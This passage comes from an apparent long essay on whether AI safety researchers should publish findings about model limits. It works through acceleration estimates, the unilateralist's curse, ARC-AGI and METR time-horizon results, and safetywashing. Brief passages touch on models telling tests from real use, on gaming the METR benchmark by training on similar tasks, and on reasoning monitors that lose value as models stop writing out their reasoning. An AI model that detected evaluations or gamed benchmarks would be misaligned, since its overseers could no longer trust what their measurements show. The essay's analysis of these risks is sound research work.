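Some alignment researchers go much further and want their colleagues to stop publishing research on AI, sharing it only in private with people they trust. They reason that alignment has to succeed before capabilities research produces something uncontrollable, so they judge a finding by which of the two it helps more. Far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, so a finding that is useful to both groups will probably help capabilities more. Publishing a finding with a warning doesn't solve the problem, because calling an idea dangerous also tells readers that it is powerful. These researchers accept that secrecy would slow alignment work, but think openness would do more harm.

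Their critics answer that laboratories already have more ideas than they can test but don't know which ones work. Finding out usually takes experiments that outsiders can't afford. Outsiders may also overestimate how new their ideas are, because they can't see what laboratories have tried in private. If the critics are right, a vague essay about missing memory does little harm, but a careful experiment showing that a particular kind of memory works could do a good deal of harm.

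Secrecy also makes it harder to think well about alignment. Researchers who are afraid of discovering something dangerous may avoid the subject, and nobody has a neutral way to decide whom to trust. People who demand complete silence ignore that some findings are much more dangerous than others, which even a rough estimate of the danger makes easier to see.

### How many days a publication saves

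For a finding about an architectural limit, we can estimate

days of acceleration = chance the finding is right × chance it redirects work × days until others would find it.

Suppose a researcher thinks a finding has a 50% chance of being right and a 2% chance of redirecting a laboratory's work, and expects others to reach it in 180 days. The expected speedup is 0.5 × 0.02 × 180, or 1.8 days.

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but some can change much more than others. If the chance that the finding is right starts at 50%, it can at most double. The chance that it redirects work could be fifty times as high, or almost zero, and the time until others find it could be a week or several years. A researcher deciding whether to publish should therefore think hardest about who would act on the finding and how soon others would reach it.

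| Invented example | Chance it is right | Chance it redirects work | Days until others find it | Days of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar complaint in a blog post | 0.9 | 0.001 | 30 | 0.03 |
| The finding above | 0.5 | 0.02 | 180 | 1.8 |
| A widely read analysis of a leading model's failures | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30 | 13.5 |
| A tested remedy for a neglected design, from a respected researcher | 0.5 | 0.2 | 720 | 72 |

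The last example does as much harm as about 2,700 blog posts of the first kind. If real findings differ anywhere near this much, publishing nothing would mostly suppress harmless work, while publishing everything would release the few findings that do most of the damage.

The estimate leaves out persuasive but wrong findings, which may slow a laboratory down. Its three factors also depend on one another. For example, a surprising finding might take others years to reach, but a laboratory is less likely to believe it.

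A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the whole field is held up until this one finding is published. At 1.8 days per finding, safety researchers who published 100 findings a year would speed up AI by 180 days a year and account for about half of all progress. That is hard to believe, so 1.8 days must be too high for an ordinary finding, though it may be about right for one that removes the main obstacle.

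### If others would soon find it anyway

Christiano guesses that sharing information about language models does more good than harm. He has defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Critics complained that RLHF had improved AI products and so sped up the race. Christiano replied that other methods worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. In general, he expected safety research to contribute only a small part of total progress in capabilities, because few people do such research and they aren't trying to speed up AI.

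*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in the months after ChatGPT's release, quotes this reply and rejects it. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the leading edge of machine learning, and they faced little commercial pressure, so an obvious idea could go unused for a long time. The main example is chain-of-thought prompting. According to Conjecture, the technique was known to a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, a few years before it became widely known. After that, laboratories began training models to reason in writing.

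This is good evidence that the last factor in the formula can be years instead of months. The delay may have mattered less than it seems, since earlier, weaker models may not have gained much from reasoning in writing. Conjecture also says that markets become efficient under heavy competition, and laboratories compete much more now than when people were playing AI Dungeon. Today, others would probably find an easy improvement to language models within months, though they might still take years to find one for an unfashionable design.

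Conjecture's other main argument is that progress compounds, so a small step taken early can bring dangerous AI much closer. A commenter on the post objected that steady exponential growth doesn't have this effect. If a discovery puts the field where it would otherwise have been in 30 days, every later milestone comes 30 days early, and further growth doesn't increase the gain. The same is true of any growth whose speed depends only on the current level of AI.

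Most discoveries advance the field only temporarily, because somebody else would have made them later. Suppose a new method makes AI 25% better on some scale, and others would have found it 180 days later. Under steady exponential growth, publishing it now gives everyone a 25% gain for 180 days. After that, AI is where it would have been anyway.

Conjecture's worry makes more sense if growth speeds up as AI improves, for instance because better models do more of the research. Suppose dangerous systems are 3,650 days away, and the time left is inversely proportional to the level of AI. Publishing the method today cuts the time to 3,650 / 1.25, or 2,920 days. If others find it after 180 days instead, the total is 180 + 3,470 / 1.25, or 2,956 days. Publishing early brings dangerous systems forward by 36 days. Compounding makes the effect last in this example, but 36 days is only a fifth of what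 the formula would give for a correct finding that was certain to redirect work.

Conjecture also warns that if every alignment researcher dismisses their own contribution as small, the contributions will add up. They will, but the total could still be small. The post is more convincing about motives. People can earn money and prestige by advancing capabilities, so they will find reasons to do it more easily than reasons not to. Conjecture wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety. This standard suits someone who builds a stronger model on purpose, but it would be very demanding for someone who only wants to explain why a model fails.

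### What ARC-AGI did to the limits it exposed

ARC-AGI is the best-known series of tests built to expose what AI can't do. François Chollet created the first version in 2019 to distinguish between the skills a system has absorbed from data and its ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It used the coloured grid puzzles that BDH-CQ later attempted. The second version, from 2025, kept the grids but relied more on puzzles that combine several rules and are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of simple programs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, also offers prizes for progress on them. Its first contest, in 2024, offered more than $1 million and required winners to publish their code.

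The third version came out in March 2026 and consists of simple games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human baseline, and people could solve every game. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with those people.

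Neither of the later versions stayed difficult for long. The top score on version 2 was 3.0% in May 2025, and a table by OpenAI lists it as 95.0% in September 2026. On version 3, the top score rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

During those six months, one case followed the path from diagnosis to remedy almost exactly, although the remedy raised a score only in OpenAI's own runs and not in ARC Prize's official results. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* describes ARC Prize's analysis of the failures of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this analysis inspired it to look at how its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was playing.

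OpenAI found that much of the trouble came from the harness, the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

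ARC Prize's analysis clearly redirected work but probably sped up AI very little. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so the last factor in the formula was close to zero. Outside developers who followed the company's advice to turn the settings on may have gained something. Otherwise, the episode corrected a measurement that had made the model look worse than it was.

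The later jump to 62.7%, by contrast, came from a new model. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% came from a harness that preserves Astra's hidden reasoning, while Sol had used the standard one. On the standard harness, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

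The benchmark may have caused some of that rise. A high score is good advertising, and OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes praise from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize describes a feedback loop between new research questions and advances in capabilities. A laboratory seeking a better score could also train its model on similar games.

But the skills were probably improving anyway. OpenAI notes that Sol had already beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after Sol's training data ended. Epoch's index also rose steadily while scores on version 2 rose sharply. If the test had sped up AI as a whole, we would expect the index to have risen faster.

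Steady progress can also produce a sudden rise on a single test. In Epoch's formula, a score depends on α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's steepness. If the formula's S-shaped curve is the standard logistic one, a score of 0.5% corresponds to −5.3 on this scale and 62.7% to +0.5. A model halfway between them would score only about 8%. Scores on version 3 rose 5.8 units in six months, while scores on version 2 rose 6.4 units in sixteen. The faster rise could mean that OpenAI worked on the skills in version 3, or only that version 3 has a steeper curve. The formula is also only a rough fit for a score based on efficiency.

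General progress therefore probably explains most of the rise, although nobody has measured how much the benchmark contributed. One way to measure this would be to compare Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 with its gain on other unfamiliar games that no laboratory had seen or competed over. A much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 would suggest targeted work.

ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Getting better at grid puzzles has little direct value to a laboratory, but a good public test of self-improvement would give every laboratory a target for the ability that could speed up AI the most.

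### One researcher among many

When a researcher is unsure whether to publish a finding, others may have already made the same discovery and decided to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that in such situations someone will act more often than would be best, even if everyone wants only the common good.

Suppose N researchers could each publish a finding whose true value to the world is V, which is negative. Each of them estimates V with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, one researcher keeps quiet with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one publishes is

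P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each researcher has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake.

| Researchers who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is biased or selfish, but the most optimistic researcher decides for everyone. In a larger group, the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

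Without communicating, researchers can each compensate by requiring a stronger case before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of possible findings vary as much as the errors in estimating them, each of two researchers should publish only when they estimate a finding's value at above 0.54, and each of four only when they estimate it at above 1. With four researchers, the stricter rule cuts the chance of publishing the harmful finding from 50% to about 9%. A finding with a true value of +1 would still be published 94% of the time, because only one of the four estimates has to exceed 1.

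A researcher who can't do this calculation can imagine a vote among everyone able to publish the finding, and go ahead only if a majority would agree. Asking a few of them privately is better, although it spreads the information. Ruthenis called for a similar norm in the title of a 2023 post, *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, where "exfohazardous" means dangerous to spread. Researchers can also agree to pause work as a group. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks, and a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines for resuming them.

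But other researchers' silence is hard to interpret. They may have thought the finding too dangerous or too obvious to publish, or they may not have discovered it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and a bomb of unprecedented power. He told nobody at first, and correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

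The model also assumes that people make independent errors. Safety researchers often read the same essays and know one another, so they may all be too optimistic or all be too cautious, and a vote wouldn't correct that.

The unilateralist's curse matters most when many people could publish, but that is also when one person's restraint achieves least. If twenty researchers have the same finding, one of them will probably publish it soon, and they can delay it only by agreeing on a rule. If only one researcher has it and nobody else is close, the curse does not apply, but the decision whether to publish could change the date of a discovery by years. That researcher should worry less about others publishing and more about being wrong, and has good reason to ask someone likely to disagree.

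Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which any one person can block something useful. A single co-author can block a paper if everyone has to approve publication, and a cautious funder can do the same if the laboratory needs its consent. When many people hold a veto, whoever makes the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, so valuable findings stay hidden too often.

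One objection to conforming is that much progress has come from people who ignored their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote could include people who aren't able to act themselves. A vote on whether to publish an AI finding might include people who will live with the consequences but could never have made the discovery. They would have to vote without learning the details, because telling them would already be a form of publication.

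## What knowledge of the limits is worth

Research on architectural limits can speed up AI, which is its main drawback. Its main benefit is that people can choose better precautions when they know what models can't do and how long that is likely to last. How much this helps depends on which decisions the knowledge would change and who makes them.

### Decisions that depend on a limit

If a model can't carry out a long cyberattack by itself, thieves who copy it gain less, and its developer can spend less guarding it. Christiano notes that arguments about security at AI companies mostly depend on estimates of what current and near-future systems can do.

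Funders of safety research face a similar choice. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are worth paying for as long as models have to write out long reasoning. If models will soon no longer need to, the money would do more good in methods that read their internal activations.

Laboratories also have to decide how much safety research to hand over to AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of models on research tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A laboratory that takes these results seriously might let AI systems search for better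 training methods but wouldn't let them judge whether a new model is safe.

Some decisions have an explicit trigger, such as the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches it when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the difference. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, which is almost exactly the threshold, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company's stock market filing says only that it "may imminently meet" it. A government deciding when to act would face the same uncertainty.

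### Christiano's case for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano defends publishing tests, their results, and descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly. He would also publish small improvements in agent design when researchers can't easily separate them from the results.

He argues that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions, even when they mean to be careful. They may wrongly assume, for example, that a model can't distinguish a test from real use. Unless a serious incident comes first, when governments act on dangerous capabilities will depend largely on what they know about them. Clear evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend.

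Christiano expects the same information to speed up AI much less. People who work with language models already have a good sense of their abilities, so published results mostly teach outsiders. The people keenest to speed up AI are already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm adds little. He also thinks progress up to 2023 came mainly from making models larger and more efficient, and little from understanding their failures in detail. He writes that even chain-of-thought prompting appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, but didn't spread because few people had access to the model and the technique didn't yet work very well.

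| Step in the case | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Underestimating models leads to weak precautions | An argument, with examples of how it could happen |
| Outsiders learn more than insiders from published results | An argument from who already works with the models |
| Progress depended little on understanding failures | Christiano's reading of the field in 2023 |
| Better understanding could cut risk by tens of percent | A guess |
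| The benefits are 5 to 10 times the cost of acceleration | What he calls "a wild guess" |

Christiano says the essay is not a complete or convincing argument for his view. The last row depends heavily on the one above it. If better understanding cut the risk by 3% instead of 30%, a ratio between 5 and 10 would fall to between 0.5 and 1, and sharing would no longer be clearly worthwhile.

He doesn't accept that silence is the safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe. He also doesn't think the unilateralist's curse applies, since he believes most safety researchers favour sharing. He would become more sceptical if most of them turned out to oppose it.

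Christiano's argument supports some research on architectural limits more than the rest. It is mostly about people who underestimate AI models, and someone who trusts a limit too much makes the same mistake. The argument therefore supports checking whether a limit still holds more than announcing one. It also supports reporting a test score more than explaining why the model failed. Christiano lists a better understanding of limitations as one of the two main ways that information can speed up progress.

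### A worked example

Suppose a developer can spend 10 units on precautions against a dangerous ability. The precautions are unnecessary if an architectural limit keeps the model from having that ability. If the limit fails and the developer has taken no precautions, the damage is 100 units.

The developer assigns a probability of 0.95 to the limit holding. Skipping the precautions then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5. Taking them has a loss of 10, so the developer skips them. With perfect information, the developer would take precautions only when the limit had failed, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. The information is therefore worth 5 − 0.5, or 4.5.

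If q is the probability that the limit fails, the general formula is

value of perfect information = min(10, 100q) − 10q.

| Probability that the limit holds | Best choice without information | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Skip precautions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | Skip precautions | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
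| 0.50 | Take precautions | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The information is worth most at 0.90, where the developer has no reason to prefer either option. At 0.95 it prevents disasters. At 0.50 the developer would have taken precautions anyway, so the information only saves money when the precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

Real tests make mistakes, so suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the limit holds. For a developer who starts at 0.95, the chance of a warning is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%. After a warning, the chance that the limit has failed is about 17%, high enough to justify precautions. After a reassuring result, it is about 1%. The chance that the limit has failed and the test misses it is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The expected loss is 0.23 × 10 for precautions plus 0.01 × 100 for missed failures, or 3.3 in total. This test is worth 1.7, compared with 4.5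 for a test that makes no mistakes.

For a developer who starts at 0.50, the same test is worth nothing. After a reassuring result, there is still a 20% chance that the limit has failed, so the developer should take precautions whatever the result. A developer who treated the test as perfect would skip them after a reassuring result, raising the expected loss from 10 without the test to 15 with it.

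### Comparing the value with the cost of acceleration

To compare these values with the harm from publishing, suppose that each day by which dangerous systems arrive sooner does 1 unit of harm. The middling finding in the earlier estimate sped up AI by 1.8 days, which is probably too high for ordinary findings. If publishing it gave one outside decision-maker perfect information, worth 4.5, the net gain would be 2.7. If the finding came from the 80% test, it would be worth 1.7, slightly less than the harm. The tested remedy that sped up AI by 72 days would have to give perfect information for 16 decisions of this size to break even. The figure of 1 unit per day is invented, and someone who set it at a tenth of a unit would publish far more.

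The calculation supports studying a limit whenever the result could change somebody's precautions and the information is worth more than the resources the study uses. Publishing the result needs a further reason. If the laboratory that ran the study is also the only one deciding on precautions, it gets the full value of 4.5 without publishing, and publishing only adds the harm from acceleration. Publishing helps when a regulator, a funder or another laboratory has to decide on precautions and doesn't know the results.

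Outsiders may also need the information even when the laboratory makes the decision. Suppose society would lose 100 units from a failure but the laboratory would lose only 5. The laboratory would skip precautions that cost 10 even if it knew for certain that the limit had failed. In that case, the information has value only if it reaches someone who can make the laboratory act.

### Telling only a few people

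A researcher can tell selected people about a remedy without publishing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a regulator who learns of the 72-day remedy will leak it. Telling the regulator then causes an average loss of 3.6 units, less than the 4.5 gained from a better decision. Telling another person who has no decision to make would add the same risk and no benefit. The regulator may not even need to know the remedy, since knowing that a limit could soon disappear is often enough.

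METR's study of Anthropic was an attempt to share conclusions without the evidence behind them. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

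Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that this evidence could speed up other developers. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), adds that it was commercially sensitive and accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because a company protecting its profits would also withhold information that would help its rivals.

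The arrangement did give outsiders information they couldn't have got from Anthropic's own publications. METR compared the company's public risk report with the private version and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

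Readers still have to trust METR more than they should. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Extra readers are most useful for evidence like that. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had read too much into a survey of how people used its models. Nobody outside the two organisations can look for similar mistakes in the evidence Anthropic removed.

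### The costs of closed safety research

Secrecy also slows safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that laboratories waste effort by solving the same problems separately, and may release models that a rival's unpublished method would have made safer. Independent researchers have to guess what the laboratories are working on, so they may repeat that work, or neglect an obvious project because they assume a laboratory is already doing it.

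The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. The essay cites a former OpenAI employee who wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind holds back some papers for six months. The essay's author is confident that laboratories keep some safety research private but less sure why, and suspects that most of it goes unpublished for dull reasons such as lack of time.

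A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that it was much harder to get approval to publish a problem without a solution. When the problem is an architectural limit, the solution is usually the part that speeds up AI. A company that publishes a limit only when it also has a solution protects its reputation, but helps its competitors more than it would by reporting the limit alone.

The essay accepts that researchers should withhold some work, including safety findings that would also improve capabilities. It presents the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a reason for some hope. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share information through the Forum about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The example supports this kind of limited sharing, though here the information mostly reaches companies that could use it to speed up. The full agreement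 isn't public, and a commenter on the essay asks how many staff the Forum has and whom they answer to.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are a good test of Christiano's case, because they are among the best-known published measurements of what AI can't yet do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to the model's results. If t is the human time, the curve is

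chance of success = σ(a − b log t),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that Epoch also uses and a and b are fitted for each model. The horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 50%. In the original paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the best models had reached around 110 minutes.

Forecasters took up the measure quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, now asks its panel to predict METR's results. Evidence that governments have based decisions on those results is harder to find. People have at least used METR's work to make demands of governments. Mowshowitz, for example, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full November report.

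The tasks soon became too easy. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that most of them took people eight hours or less and that leading models could already do many of them. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond them, and METR has to infer that length from the shape of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that on 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

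Analysts' choices matter more near that edge. In March, METR (2026) estimated that allowing for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that such errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then be as short as 4 hours or as long as 23. A government planning for the next two years can therefore make good use of the trend, but a company deciding whether today's model needs stronger security depends on the horizon itself, which is much less certain.

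Even the trend in time horizons is easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

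Publishing a measure also gives developers a target. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range covered by only 14 tasks. The task topics were public, so a laboratory could have trained its models on similar work, perhaps unintentionally. A commenter replied that the evidence for exponential progress also includes six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data.

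### Did better information improve forecasts?

Experts have often underestimated AI, as Christiano feared. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked panelists to predict the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the Institute concluded that experts were substantially underestimating progress. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a commenter points out that earlier models had together already solved three.

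In a second survey, experts forecast METR's own measure. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a new figure for Mythos of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was still below the forecast, but with more than seven months of the year left, the forecast looked likely to prove too low.

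But forecasts err in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its forecasters for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI does in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR's benchmark had reached the end of its 16-hour range in May. People who relied only on the published horizons could therefore have overestimated AI's ability in everyday research.

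The reaction to METR's study of Anthropic is the strongest support for Christiano's claim about outsiders. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They are some of the best-informed people outside the companies, and they were surprised by what Anthropic's staff could already see. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project then revised its forecasts, and that Christiano now expects very rapid progress and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

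Changed forecasts don't necessarily lead to stronger precautions. OpenAI reports that its researchers' recorded work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and that the growth sped up significantly after the company responded to the Hugging Face attack. This fits Christiano's exception for serious incidents, and it suggests that one attack did more to increase safety work at OpenAI than years of published measurements.

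## How to slow capability research while sparing safety research

Published measurements of AI have so far changed forecasts more than precautions. People who want safety research to keep up can also try to hold back research that makes AI more capable while letting safety research go ahead. To do that, laboratories, funders and governments need some way to tell the two apart, which is difficult because much of what helps one also helps the other.

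### Bostrom's principle and Nielsen's doubts

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his 2019 advice to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones. His priority is to slow technologies that raise existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction, and speed up those that lower it. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

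Scientists often object that blocking research is futile because someone will eventually develop any useful technology. Bostrom replies that even if this is true, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also notes that scientists almost never make this objection to extra funding, which would be just as futile if others were going to do the work anyway.

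In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies the principle favours. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI, or might help companies and governments influence what people think. In Nielsen's experience, informed people often find such cases obvious but give opposite answers. Bostrom's own 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help with other risks, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective.

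The same doubt applies to alignment research. AI companies argue that they have to build stronger systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen agrees that this helps with the ordinary alignment problem, but expects it also to lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned. He adds that the principle relies on more technology to fix the problems technology causes, which shifts power towards technical experts. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people.

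These doubts apply most strongly to long-range judgments about whole technologies. Nielsen accepts that we can often tell whether an existing technology raises or lowers risk, and he recommends that independent evaluators keep reassessing such judgments. Someone deciding about an architectural limit needs to know what one change to one kind of model would do over the next few years, which is a narrower question than whether AI is good for the world. A laboratory can test part of the answer before releasing the model.

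Nielsen also suggests where protective work is likely to be missing. Markets supply safety well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see the cause. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer planes. Markets do badly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. An AI company will therefore pay to reduce the false answers that annoy its customers, but it has less reason to keep its models' reasoning readable, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

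### A test for a single project

Safety research can unintentionally speed up AI progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a capabilities externality. They want researchers to show that a project improves safety relative to general ability, because more capable models often do better on safety tests too. On their checklist, researchers answer how the project might hasten dangerous AI, whether capabilities researchers already work on the same tasks, and whether general cognitive ability strongly predicts how well people do at the skill in question.

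Truthfulness is one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples. A truthful model has to be accurate, calibrated (when it is 90% sure, it is right 90% of the time) and honest (it states what it believes). They count calibration and honesty as safety goals, but accuracy as a capability. A project that makes a model more truthful could therefore be mostly safety work or mostly capabilities work.

The pace model gives a rough numerical test. Let x be the safety work a project adds, d the number of days by which it brings dangerous systems forward, and s the safety work the whole field does in a day. Then

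net safety work = x − s × d.

Suppose the field completes 2 units of safety work a day and a project adds 10 units in total. The project breaks even if it speeds up AI by 5 days. If it speeds up AI by 1.8 days, like the middling finding in the earlier estimate, the net gain is 6.4 units. If it speeds up AI by 72 days, like the tested remedy for a neglected design, the net loss is 134 units.

This test is more lenient than a rule against any externality and allows some work with obvious commercial uses. But lawmakers and diplomats also lose the d days, and s doesn't count their work, so a project that barely passes may still do harm. The project's staff should also subtract from x whatever safety work they would have done instead. Since they are likely to be optimistic about both numbers, a funder could ask someone with no stake in the project to estimate them.

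If companies would soon solve the problem anyway, x and d are both small. The project brings a safety benefit forward by a few weeks and speeds up AI by a few days at most. It may pass the test, but its staff could probably do more good on a problem that companies neglect.

### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in the tests that safety researchers use. The title is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

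They started with the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the tests that best captures the differences between models. If z(m, b) is model m's rescaled score on test b, and w(b) is that test's weight, then

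general ability of m = sum over b of w(b) × z(m, b).

This one number accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the scores. The team then ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For n models whose two ranks differ by e₁, e₂ and so on, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

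| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | About 0.8 |
| Moral judgment (ETHICS) | About 0.8 |
| Accuracy and calibration combined (Brier score) | About 0.95 |
| Calibration alone | About 0.2 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Low or negative |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | Strongly negative |

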